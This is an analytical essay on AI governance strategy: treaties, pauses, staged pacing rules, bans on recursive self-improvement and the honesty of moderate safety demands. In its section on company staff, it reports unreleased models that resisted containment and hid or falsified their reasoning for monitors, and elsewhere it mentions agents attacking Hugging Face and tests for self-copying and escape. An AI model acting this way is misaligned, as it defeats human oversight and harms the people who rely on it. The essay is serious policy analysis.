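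A treaty would take time too. MIRI describes a path on which the United States and China, before adopting the draft, first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then tell each other more about their most capable systems and largest training runs, and only later negotiate limits and test verification methods together. That could easily take as long as Levin's series of small laws. MIRI answers that political will can appear suddenly, after a disaster, a near miss or a surge of public demand, and that governments should have a worked-out agreement ready when it does. A crisis could speed up modest laws as well, but it would be a bad time to start designing inspections of data centres. The argument about time therefore gives stronger support for preparing a treaty now than for expecting one sooner than other rules.

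### Stopping too much and stopping too little

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) suggested that people who fear a machine that could destroy the world might try to prevent anyone from building it, instead of racing to build a safer one first. In November 2026 she argued that too much regulation would do far less harm than too little, because people could correct it afterwards. If a society stops AI for ten years and finds that it could safely have continued, it has lost ten years of benefits, including some lives that better medicine would have saved. If it continues and loses control, nobody is left to change the policy.

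The calculation would change if a pause never ended. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, quoted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, accepts that a pause could become permanent but thinks this is far less likely than stopping too little. Grace thinks that people who worry about a permanent halt treat the present generation as much more capable of acting than later ones. If superintelligence would be as good as its supporters hope, later generations will have strong reasons to return to it, and she sees no need to take huge risks now to avoid leaving the decision to them.

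In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) thinks that people who pause AI development might later want to resume it and be unable to. On this account, rapid AI progress depends on a wave of investment, and a pause would easily scare investors away, leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips to advance AI. wolajacy also considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. But AI would still advance slowly without the investors, so their loss would at most explain a long delay. Someone who expects extinction as the normal result of building superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, would welcome that delay.

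The worry applies more strongly to MIRI's agreement than to a simple pause in training. The draft restricts research into more efficient AI chips as well as algorithms, so it would largely close even the slow route. Either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place, because any fundamental change needs the council's unanimous consent. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time the others could act to ensure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Members would review the agreement every three years. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, and their suggested conditions for lifting it include years of successful alignment research and a consensus that the methods work. Grace is probably right that people would not forget about AI, but whether they could restart it would depend partly on how well the negotiators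 had designed the terms for ending the halt.

### A demand that is easy to state

ControlAI makes a more practical case in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which has two steps. The first is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including every legislator as well as officials, journalists and civil society groups, and ask them to take a position. Any citizen can take part. ControlAI calls the plan "simple, obvious even" and says this is intentional. It wants countries to pass their own laws first and use them to build pressure for a treaty.

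A legislator who has ten minutes for the subject can understand a request to forbid AI that might escape human control. Whether a reporting rule should cover incidents during testing is much harder to judge, and a legislator who agrees that it should may not feel that much is at stake. Voters can also easily see who supports a plain demand. MIRI reached a similar conclusion in its 2024 communications strategy, arguing that only the full message will move people to take measures this large. It accepted that in the short term some people would refuse to take its staff seriously or stop inviting them, and hoped to keep a reputation for straight talk. There is some evidence that this approach can win a hearing. The essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, though critical of opening with extinction, credits a three-person ControlAI team with persuading over a hundred British parliamentarians.

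Levin had argued the reverse, that radical requests take more explaining. Both can be true at different stages, because the aim of a ban is easy to explain but the law itself is complicated. ControlAI's list includes a licensing system for advanced AI and a requirement that companies show, before they run a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. Those are technical demands, and an official would have to decide what evidence is enough. A simple goal can win a politician's support, but most of the law would still have to be drafted. Passing national laws first would also leave the first country to act exposed to its rivals until a treaty arrived.

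### Weighing a likely small gain against an unlikely large one

People who agree on the danger can still choose different campaigns, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a modest law has a 60% chance of passing and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, while a ban has a 2% chance and would cut it by 30 points. Multiplying the chance by the reduction gives 0.6 points for each, so a small change in any of these estimates would make one campaign look better than the other.

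| Assumption | Modest law | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Original guesses | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The ban has a 1% chance | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The ban has a 3% chance | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The modest law cuts risk by 2 points | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| The ban cuts risk by 10 points | 0.6 | 0.2 |

No government has ever banned superintelligence, so there is no track record for judging whether a ban has a 1% or a 3% chance, yet this difference alone decides which campaign looks better. The last row shows how much depends on the argument about sufficiency. Someone who puts the total risk at 10% cannot believe that a ban would reduce it by 30 percentage points. For that person, a ban would need a 6% chance to match the modest law. Someone who thinks extinction is almost certain would expect a ban to reduce the risk by far more than 30 points, and might expect the modest law not to reduce it at all.

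The calculation also treats the two campaigns as separate. If talk of a ban made legislators suspicious of all AI regulation and lowered the modest law's chance from 60% to 50%, the modest law would be worth 0.1 points less. The modest law's effect on the ban could be larger. If passing the modest law gave regulators experience and raised the ban's later chance from 2% to 4%, the modest law would be worth 0.96 points instead of 0.6. If legislators instead decided they had dealt with AI, and the ban's chance fell to 1%, the modest law would be worth only 0.42 points.

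Repeated attempts favour the ban. If it has an independent 2% chance of succeeding each year, it has about an 18% chance of succeeding within ten years, which is worth 5.5 points. The modest law can never be worth more than 1 point, however often its supporters try. But real attempts are not independent, since a legislature that finds a ban absurd one year will probably find it absurd the next. And if superintelligence is two years away, there is time for only two attempts, which would be worth about 1.2 points for the ban and 0.84 for the modest law.

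## The case for staged and conditional demands

Some advocates want governments to build the means of slowing or stopping AI development now, but to use them only when the danger reaches a stated point. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls this "building the brakes". In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) starts from the fact that safety work takes time, and at some stage people may need more time than a race allows. In his view, an opponent of restraint who admits that this could realistically happen has a plan to die if it does. The argument doesn't require catastrophe to be likely, so people who put the risk at 10% and people who put it at 90% can both want brakes, although they will disagree about when to press them.

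Carlsmith separates "red-lighting" (halting progress) from "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe enough). Red-lighting only requires inspectors to know that nobody is training a stronger model, while green-lighting requires some institution to judge whether a system is safe. He expects countries that distrust each other to find that judgment hard to make without sharing their algorithms. They could halt first and design the approvals later, but only if the halt lasts. He warns, as MIRI does, that better algorithms could erode it.

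Carlsmith also warns that restraint could concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian governments, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He still favours trying hard, and is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about treaties. His trigger is stronger evidence of danger, but he doesn't propose who should judge that evidence.

### A request for tools

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day, the number had passed 1,200 (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers included Amodei, chief scientists from several companies, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who published the full text in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*. They wrote that companies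 could be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The statement sets no trigger and gives nobody the power to decide, and development would continue while people built the tools. OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. According to The AI Daily Brief, some safety advocates felt vindicated, while others thought the signers were still holding back. A poster known as Roon said he would press a magic button that day for a global slowdown.

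Mowshowitz defended the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that without groundwork, governments will be unable to coordinate or will have to do so by much worse means. This is convincing for international agreements, because countries need ways to check each other's data centres. It is less convincing for one country acting alone. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks the United States could make its companies slow down now with little preparation, though more preparation would make this cheaper and more effective.

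### Halting first and restarting under rules

In July 2026, the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a more ambitious plan called *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote it, told Axios that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems, as reported in *First look*.

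Plan A begins with a halt. In *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, each country declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world pauses new training runs, while existing models stay in use. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. Plan A is therefore a maximal demand at the start, and its stages govern how the pause ends. Even this slow route would be disruptive. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that, in the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

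Critics have also found gaps in the way out. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing, and how each could destroy the other's if willing to lose its own, but contains no decision procedures, which is Carlsmith's green-lighting problem. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose. He thought openness and mutual deterrence would be a significant improvement even if countries otherwise had to improvise case by case.

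Deterrence may also be fragile. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a country could copy its model weights and research elsewhere just before the others destroyed its data centres, and then lead the race to rebuild. Deterrence could fail if the others took days to respond. The longer a halt lasts, the more unused computing power a defector could turn to training.

### Slowing one country's companies

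In August the AI Futures Project turned to what the United States could do by itself. *How to pace the US frontier* sets the trigger for aggressive pacing at "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. The team was confident that aggressive pacing should begin by then, but disagreed about whether it should begin immediately. All of them wanted to pilot a moderate version right away.

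The crudest option is a temporary pause, enforced by making companies spend all their computing on serving customers with existing models. A softer version would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code. A firm that used the safety share to improve its products would pay the whole cost and give its rivals the benefit, so regulators would not need to decide which research counted as safety. The group assumes that some of the safety research would improve capabilities anyway, by as much as spending another 5% of computing on them would.

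Another option would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. This would slow progress most when it was fastest, which is when the group thinks extra time is most valuable. A rule based on a fixed share of computing would gain most of its time earlier, when models are weaker. Auditors inside the companies would check compliance with either rule.

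The group prefers a system that would cap risk directly, though it would be the hardest to run. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would forbid it to exceed a limit such as 1% a month. In the group's example, this would lower the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. The limit is not strict, since three companies each running a 1% risk every month would reach a combined 40% in about 17 months. The group contrasts it with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It defends the limit as what America might achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

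The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, while MIRI estimates six months. The group puts the American lead at only four to eight months, but expects catching up to take longer because Chinese companies get much of their progress by learning from American models. On either estimate, a national slowdown would gain only months unless it became international.

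The group acknowledges that waiting for the trigger has its own risks. A government might change its mind, or officials might not agree that AI had passed the milestone until it had passed a more dangerous one. In August the team's median dates for Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. A November update from the AI Futures Project was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If that is right, a government that wants brakes in place before the trigger has about a year to build them.

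### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's proposals became stronger during 2026. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that he left more aggressive regulation for later, if AI became more of a threat. In a September essay, he argued that AI development itself had to slow down, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in this order: evaluators inside the companies, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

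He also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. Models then were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave, so researchers could have done little with the time. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, and he believes an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a serious argument against a 2023 pause, but it assumes alignment research was the only use for the time. Governments could also have spent it building institutions that they now have to improvise.

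*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation in November that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. It also includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones. A company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Training would continue during the wait, because Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

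Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself. It also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The gap between 14 days and the legal version's 60 to 90 suggests how much of the delay Amodei thinks his company can bear alone. Even the legal version is far shorter than the AI Futures Project's nine months, and would presumably allow much less time for safety research.

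### Bans on self-improvement

In September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*). Until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, the act would ban models that improve themselves recursively or change their own goals or shutdown controls. Other AI development could continue, but only with a licence. The agency would license training and release, and independent auditors inside every frontier company would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties.

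Representative Greg Casar, who sponsored the wider superintelligence ban with Sanders, also backs the narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in Reason, reported that he called it a priority for the next Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, as Parekh noted in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), which improves the chance of a hearing. President Trump could still veto a bill.

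Such a ban targets the process that could make AI advance too fast to control, and leaves alone products that people already use. It is hard to decide where assistance ends and self-improvement begins, since AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. A strict reading of the ban would disrupt much of their current work, while a loose one might cover only a system that ran the whole process without people. The AI Futures Project faces the same problem with its nine-month rule, and thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research with some practice.

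### Who sets the conditions

People who want a halt distrust conditional promises because companies help write the conditions and profit as long as the conditions aren't met. OpenAI endorsed the employees' statement without committing to a date or measurement. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, which leaves the company to decide whether the condition is met. Anthropic has already rewritten one such condition in its scaling policy, dropping a promise to slow down. Khanna's bill partly answers this objection because he based it on talks with safety nonprofits, including MIRI, and not on what AI executives wanted.

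David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also thinks the companies are serving themselves, but he concludes that the government should stay out. In August he argued that "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers, would create queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. By September Sacks was suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. When Amodei published his November outline, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to the December Axios report *AI leaders beg*.

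The suspicion extends beyond opponents of regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to pace. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. A company's interest in the outcome doesn't make its proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to write the details.

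Sacks also objects that companies that want to slow down need nobody's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Anthropic's own delays show that he is partly right. But *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) explains that such delays stay short because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

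How easily companies could capture a rule depends on its form. The AI Futures Project admits that companies would press assessors to call their systems safe, and that a hostile government could use the same assessments to punish a company it disliked. Requiring a nine-month wait or a fixed share of computing leaves less room for dispute. These cruder rules match the danger less closely, but they are safer when neither side trusts the people applying them.

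Staged demands vary widely in strength, which is clearest from what would happen under each if officials did nothing. Under Khanna's bill self-improving AI would stay illegal, and under Plan A new training would stay paused, so both are stronger than their conditional wording suggests. The employees' statement on its own would leave companies free to continue, which makes it a moderate demand, even if the tools it requests could later be used to enforce a halt. Amodei's outline lies between these, because the waiting period would apply automatically but training would go on unless the government blocked it. How far it goes beyond a moderate demand depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. Officials might rarely block a training run if they had to show that it was dangerous, whereas the law would work much like licensing if the developer had to show that it was safe.

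## Whether modest demands contradict the claimed risk of extinction

Some people who warn that AI could kill everyone have asked lawmakers for little more than information. Amodei, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, wrote in June 2026 that many safety advocates, including his own company, had so far focused on measures like transparency laws, export controls on chips and data about AI's effect on jobs. One might doubt that these people mean what they say, since nobody who expected one flight in ten to crash would be satisfied with a rule that airlines must report crashes.

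Some campaigners for a halt think moderates are hiding how much they want one. Sceptics think that nobody really believes the warning, and that companies repeat it because it makes their products sound powerful. These explanations conflict, because moderates who secretly want a halt do believe the warning and are more worried than their requests suggest.

A person's policy request is a poor measure of how much risk they see, because it also depends on which laws they think can pass and what each would achieve. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% might ask only for incident reports because Congress seems likely to reject anything stronger.

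### The accusation of lying

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused moderates of dishonesty. They had heard many people, including AI safety researchers, investors and politicians, reason that stopping progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) would be great but is infeasible, so they should advocate something feasible. These people thought that admitting to an extreme belief would damage their credibility on the feasible policy, so they chose their words tactically while avoiding outright falsehoods.

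Leahy and Alfour call this lying. By their definition, people lie if they hide their beliefs in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever their intentions. They claim that many people in AI safety privately agree with them that a saner world would already have stopped, and that carrying on brings more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. Their evidence is their own conversations, which readers cannot check.

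They say the silence makes it harder for anyone else to argue for a halt. When they argued for one, people told them they were in a minority within the AI safety community. They blamed this partly on researchers who publicly praised responsible scaling policies, which suggested that there was an acceptable way to continue. They tell readers who feel trapped by the Overton window that "YOU ARE the Overton window", meaning that everyone who keeps quiet because a halt sounds extreme helps to make it sound that way.

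They also describe staying quiet as lying for personal gain, because it preserves a person's access to companies and politicians. They want leading organisations to announce that AGI progress should stop, and staff and executives who share that view to say so publicly, so that everyone can coordinate around an open goal. They accept that honest people would lose out at first. They would want honesty even from someone who thought honesty would increase the danger, because they think political manoeuvring has more unintended consequences than people expect.

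Leahy and Alfour's point about collective silence applies even if the silent researchers are not lying. If a hundred researchers privately wanted a halt and only five said so, legislators would underestimate the support for one. But the point assumes that many researchers do privately want a halt, which some readers doubted. One asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or in company safety teams actually believed the statement that Leahy and Alfour wanted them to issue, and worried that the new norm would lead people to treat real disagreement as dishonesty.

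That is a serious problem for the essay, because it says that anyone can prove it wrong by calling in writing for a stop. This works only for people who want a stop. A moderate who stays silent because she thinks the risk is 2% looks just like one who thinks it is 30% but stays silent for fear of losing her influence.

### When asking for less is honest

In the most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter compared AI policy to the minimum wage. Someone might want a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. The commenter thought this was dishonest only if the campaigner misled people elsewhere about wanting $20. Similarly, a person could think a perfect society would pause AI and still consider company safety policies worth supporting.

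The commenter also said that most people wouldn't call hiding a belief a lie, though they might call it misleading. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up by one of the pair, defends a broad definition of lying that covers false statements, omission, misdirection and even mistakes about how listeners will take a remark. It accepts that lying is sometimes justified, for example to a murderer looking for your friend. Academic usage gives the broad definition some support. The business school magazine Chicago Booth reports that the researchers Huppert and Levine define dishonesty as communicating in a way that "fosters false beliefs in others". But even on a broad definition, a campaigner who asks for $15 isn't deceiving people who know about the $20.

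The reply fails if the campaigner says that $15 is all workers need, or denies wanting more when a legislator asks. A campaigner who just doesn't mention the $20 is harder to judge. Most voters know that campaigners ask for what they think they can get, so they won't infer much from the lower figure. A legislator who has just heard of AI risk has less background knowledge, and could reasonably take a request for incident reports to mean that the danger resembles the dangers in other industries that file them.

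Wages also differ from AI in how much the smaller demand achieves. A $15 minimum gives the campaigner much of what she wanted, but a published safety plan would give someone who expects superintelligence to cause extinction very little of the benefit of a halt. Asking for the plan may not be worth years of campaigning, but it isn't dishonest.

The researcher Paul Christiano was open about his request being second best. Leahy and Alfour had called his silence the most conspicuous of all, but he set out his view on the forum around the time their essay appeared there. He wrote that a long, global and well-enforced pause could significantly reduce catastrophic risk if the world were united in wanting to minimise it. He did not advocate a pause directly because the world was not united, a pause would have other drawbacks, and it seemed unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger.

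He was less sure about stopping large training runs only in the West, partly because some work might move elsewhere. Yet he thought governments that shared his view of the risk should already require protections that would often slow or pause development in practice. Readers of that post would know what he wanted most and why he was working on something smaller, but a legislator who had only heard about responsible scaling policies would not. His openness on a specialist forum therefore only partly answers the complaint.

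Amodei made a similar admission in his June essay, writing that transparency laws and the other early measures were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible". Policymakers who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like a new consumer app. He added that uncertainty about AI's effects would have made good rules hard to design even if the political will had existed, so his reasons for asking for less were not only tactical.

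Openness can backfire, because an opponent can quote a campaigner's support for a pause to make a reporting bill look like the first step toward one. An animal advocacy specialist who commented on the essay thought its standard would rule out the compromises other social movements had relied on. Another reader replied that those movements asked people to do good, whereas this one asks them not to kill everybody. The specialist answered that even with higher stakes, the task is still to find the strategy most likely to work. This is a fair defence of compromise, but advocates can compromise on a bill without hiding how dangerous they think AI is.

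### Altman's worst fear

Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 is a useful test because a senator asked him directly what he feared. Years earlier, in the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman had called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. Galef (2015) reported in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* that he also told a conference in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. That sounds partly like a joke, but he went on to say that if he were president he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research.

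The exchange appears in *Transcript*, a rush transcript published by Hendrix (2023). The witnesses were under oath. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, read Altman the sentence from his blog post, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. He asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

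Altman talked about jobs. He said the effect was hard to predict, that GPT-4 would automate some jobs away entirely, and that he was optimistic about the work that would replace them. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, then pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not employment and that he had never told the senators what it was. When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman said his worst fears were that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He added that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that he had mostly avoided specifics.

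None of this was false, since extinction would be a significant harm. But Blumenthal had misread Altman's sentence, and Altman twice passed up the chance to correct him. Two weeks later Altman signed the statement on extinction, so he was still thinking about the subject. The wage example doesn't excuse him, because it concerns a person who asks for less than she wants, and Blumenthal had asked about the danger itself. One of the forum commenters called the answer a lie of omission. It was at least an evasion, and it left senators with a milder account of the risk than the one Altman had published.

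His demands that day were not modest, however. He proposed an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape. When Senator Mazie Hirono questioned the need for licensing, he said it was meant for future systems closer to AGI, not existing ones. He therefore asked for more than his stated fears seemed to justify, and senators might have understood the reason for licensing more easily if he had used the word "extinction".

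Altman rejected the six-month pause proposed that spring, though he expected OpenAI would sometimes find something it did not understand and need to stop. Toward the end of the hearing, he said the senators should also discuss how to confront more capable systems. Marcus, who had exposed the evasion and was sitting next to Altman, told them that Altman was obviously sincere about those fears.

Two years later Altman was asking for much less. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, he told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. He said the industry did not need the government's standards institute to set AI standards, although the institute could help, and later asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". A person who secretly wants a halt might settle for mandatory vetting, but would have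 no reason to call it disastrous. His testimony fits the sceptics' explanation better than Leahy and Alfour's, though it may also reflect the change of government and a more hostile Congress.

### What staff fear and what companies request

Reporting from inside the companies makes it harder to dismiss all the warnings as marketing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

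Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether. Another debate was about whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

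The companies now ask governments for more than they did in 2025, but less than the most worried of these sources want. Amodei's November outline does not call for a general pause. Altman has praised a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. The state transparency laws already in force are much further from what the most worried sources want.

Mills does not say how many employees want training to end, so readers cannot tell whether the companies are ignoring most of their staff or a small minority. The article quotes an anonymous researcher on the danger of models smarter than people. Leahy and Alfour object to this kind of private candour, but employees who speak openly may lose their jobs. *On Lies and Liars* acknowledges that pressure and treats it as a strong sign that a person should leave the company.

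### How outsiders interpret the gap

Sceptics argue that people who really thought their product might kill everyone would stop making it. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* contrasted the companies' warnings of June 2026 with their new releases and plans to sell shares. The forum commenter who criticised Altman had made a similar point in 2023, noting that Amodei had implied in a podcast that the chance of catastrophe was 10% to 25% but had not said so in his Senate testimony, and that Anthropic had since accepted money from Google and Amazon. The commenter did not think the warnings were fake, but could see why critics took them for marketing.

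The sceptics' argument rests on a weak assumption, that a frightened person would stop. Fortune (2026), in its September report on an Anthropic resignation, quoted a researcher named Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies carried on because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would win. Someone under those pressures could fully believe the warning and still build the next model. The sceptics have a better case against particular executives, and some employees told Axios that their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

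*On Lies and Liars* predicts that if people in AI safety and the leading companies stated their views more frankly, the public would see the race to superintelligence as an extremely dangerous gamble. An experiment could test part of this by giving people the same warning, paired with a call for either a reporting law or a ban, and asking how much they believed the warning. Leahy, Alfour and their critics offer only anecdotal evidence, mainly conversations and impressions of how outsiders react.

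Anthropic's recent experience suggests that stronger requests do not automatically win people over. In September Amodei wrote that the company's warnings and support for regulation had already brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. He then made stronger proposals, which met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article for the conservative magazine National Review. However, an AI company is a poor test because critics such as Sacks already distrust its motives. A charity with nothing to sell might have more success with the same request.

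## Whether modest rules legitimise the race to build stronger AI

Even a sincere request for a modest rule could do harm if the rule helps companies to keep racing. Critics suggest at least four ways this could happen. People may infer that development which complies with the rule is acceptable, much as drivers infer from a speed limit of 70 that 65 is fine. Companies may cite their compliance when they resist stricter rules. Safety experts who help to write a rule may lend credibility to the companies that adopt it. Finally, a rule may divert attention from whether anyone should build stronger AI to how they should build it.

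Testing each mechanism means asking what would have happened without the rule. The race began before these rules existed. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published its first scaling policy, and California's transparency law took effect only in January 2026. The rules could still have helped companies continue the race with less resistance.

### The 2023 dispute over scaling policies

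Responsible scaling policies have the longest record. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied each level to what a model could do. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. The original commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

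Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the idea, defended it in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought a very good, well-implemented policy might cut the risk tenfold. He did not consider such policies a substitute for regulation, because some companies would never adopt one and voluntary promises lack adequate oversight. But he expected them to make regulation more likely by giving lawmakers existing practices to build on and making serious precautions seem legitimate. In the discussions he had seen, the likely alternative to these policies was less action. He was uneasy about the name, because private companies might still be running a 1% risk of extinction and people could reasonably object to calling that "responsible".

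Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He called scaling policies a "robustly good compromise", because people who thought the danger small or distant could still agree to stop under stated conditions. He also acknowledged that governments might treat the policies as sufficient, or copy them into law instead of doing more. He considered this risk fairly low because he expected people to treat the industry's standard as a minimum if strict rules had strong political support. Without that support, he thought a standard that included a conditional pause would be a major benefit. His argument leaves out the case where a strict law has almost enough support and a respectable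 industry standard gives wavering legislators a reason to wait.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that pause campaigners lacked a coherent policy and that scaling policies offered a concrete first step.

Leahy and Alfour thought the policies were being used to "safety-wash" the race. They objected that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that promoted the policies, had called them a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. They also wrote that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that people racing to build AGI repeated this argument against them. If their account is right, this is an early case of a company citing its own pledge against a stricter demand. But Anthropic would probably have opposed a moratorium anyway. Altman rejected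 the six-month pause that spring, before OpenAI had such a policy. At most, the policy gave Amodei a better argument, and nobody knows how many people it persuaded.

### How the promise to pause ended

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that dropped the unilateral promise to pause. In its own assessment, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with pushing the company to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

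It also explained what had gone wrong. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies ended after more powerful models had arrived. Governments had done less than the company hoped. Some of the safeguards it had imagined for later models might also be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

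Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Instead, it separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also set public goals that it would grade itself on, and promised reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

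Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some stopped giving any weight to AI companies' safety commitments. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic has always given too little attention to the harm that existing AI does. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety".

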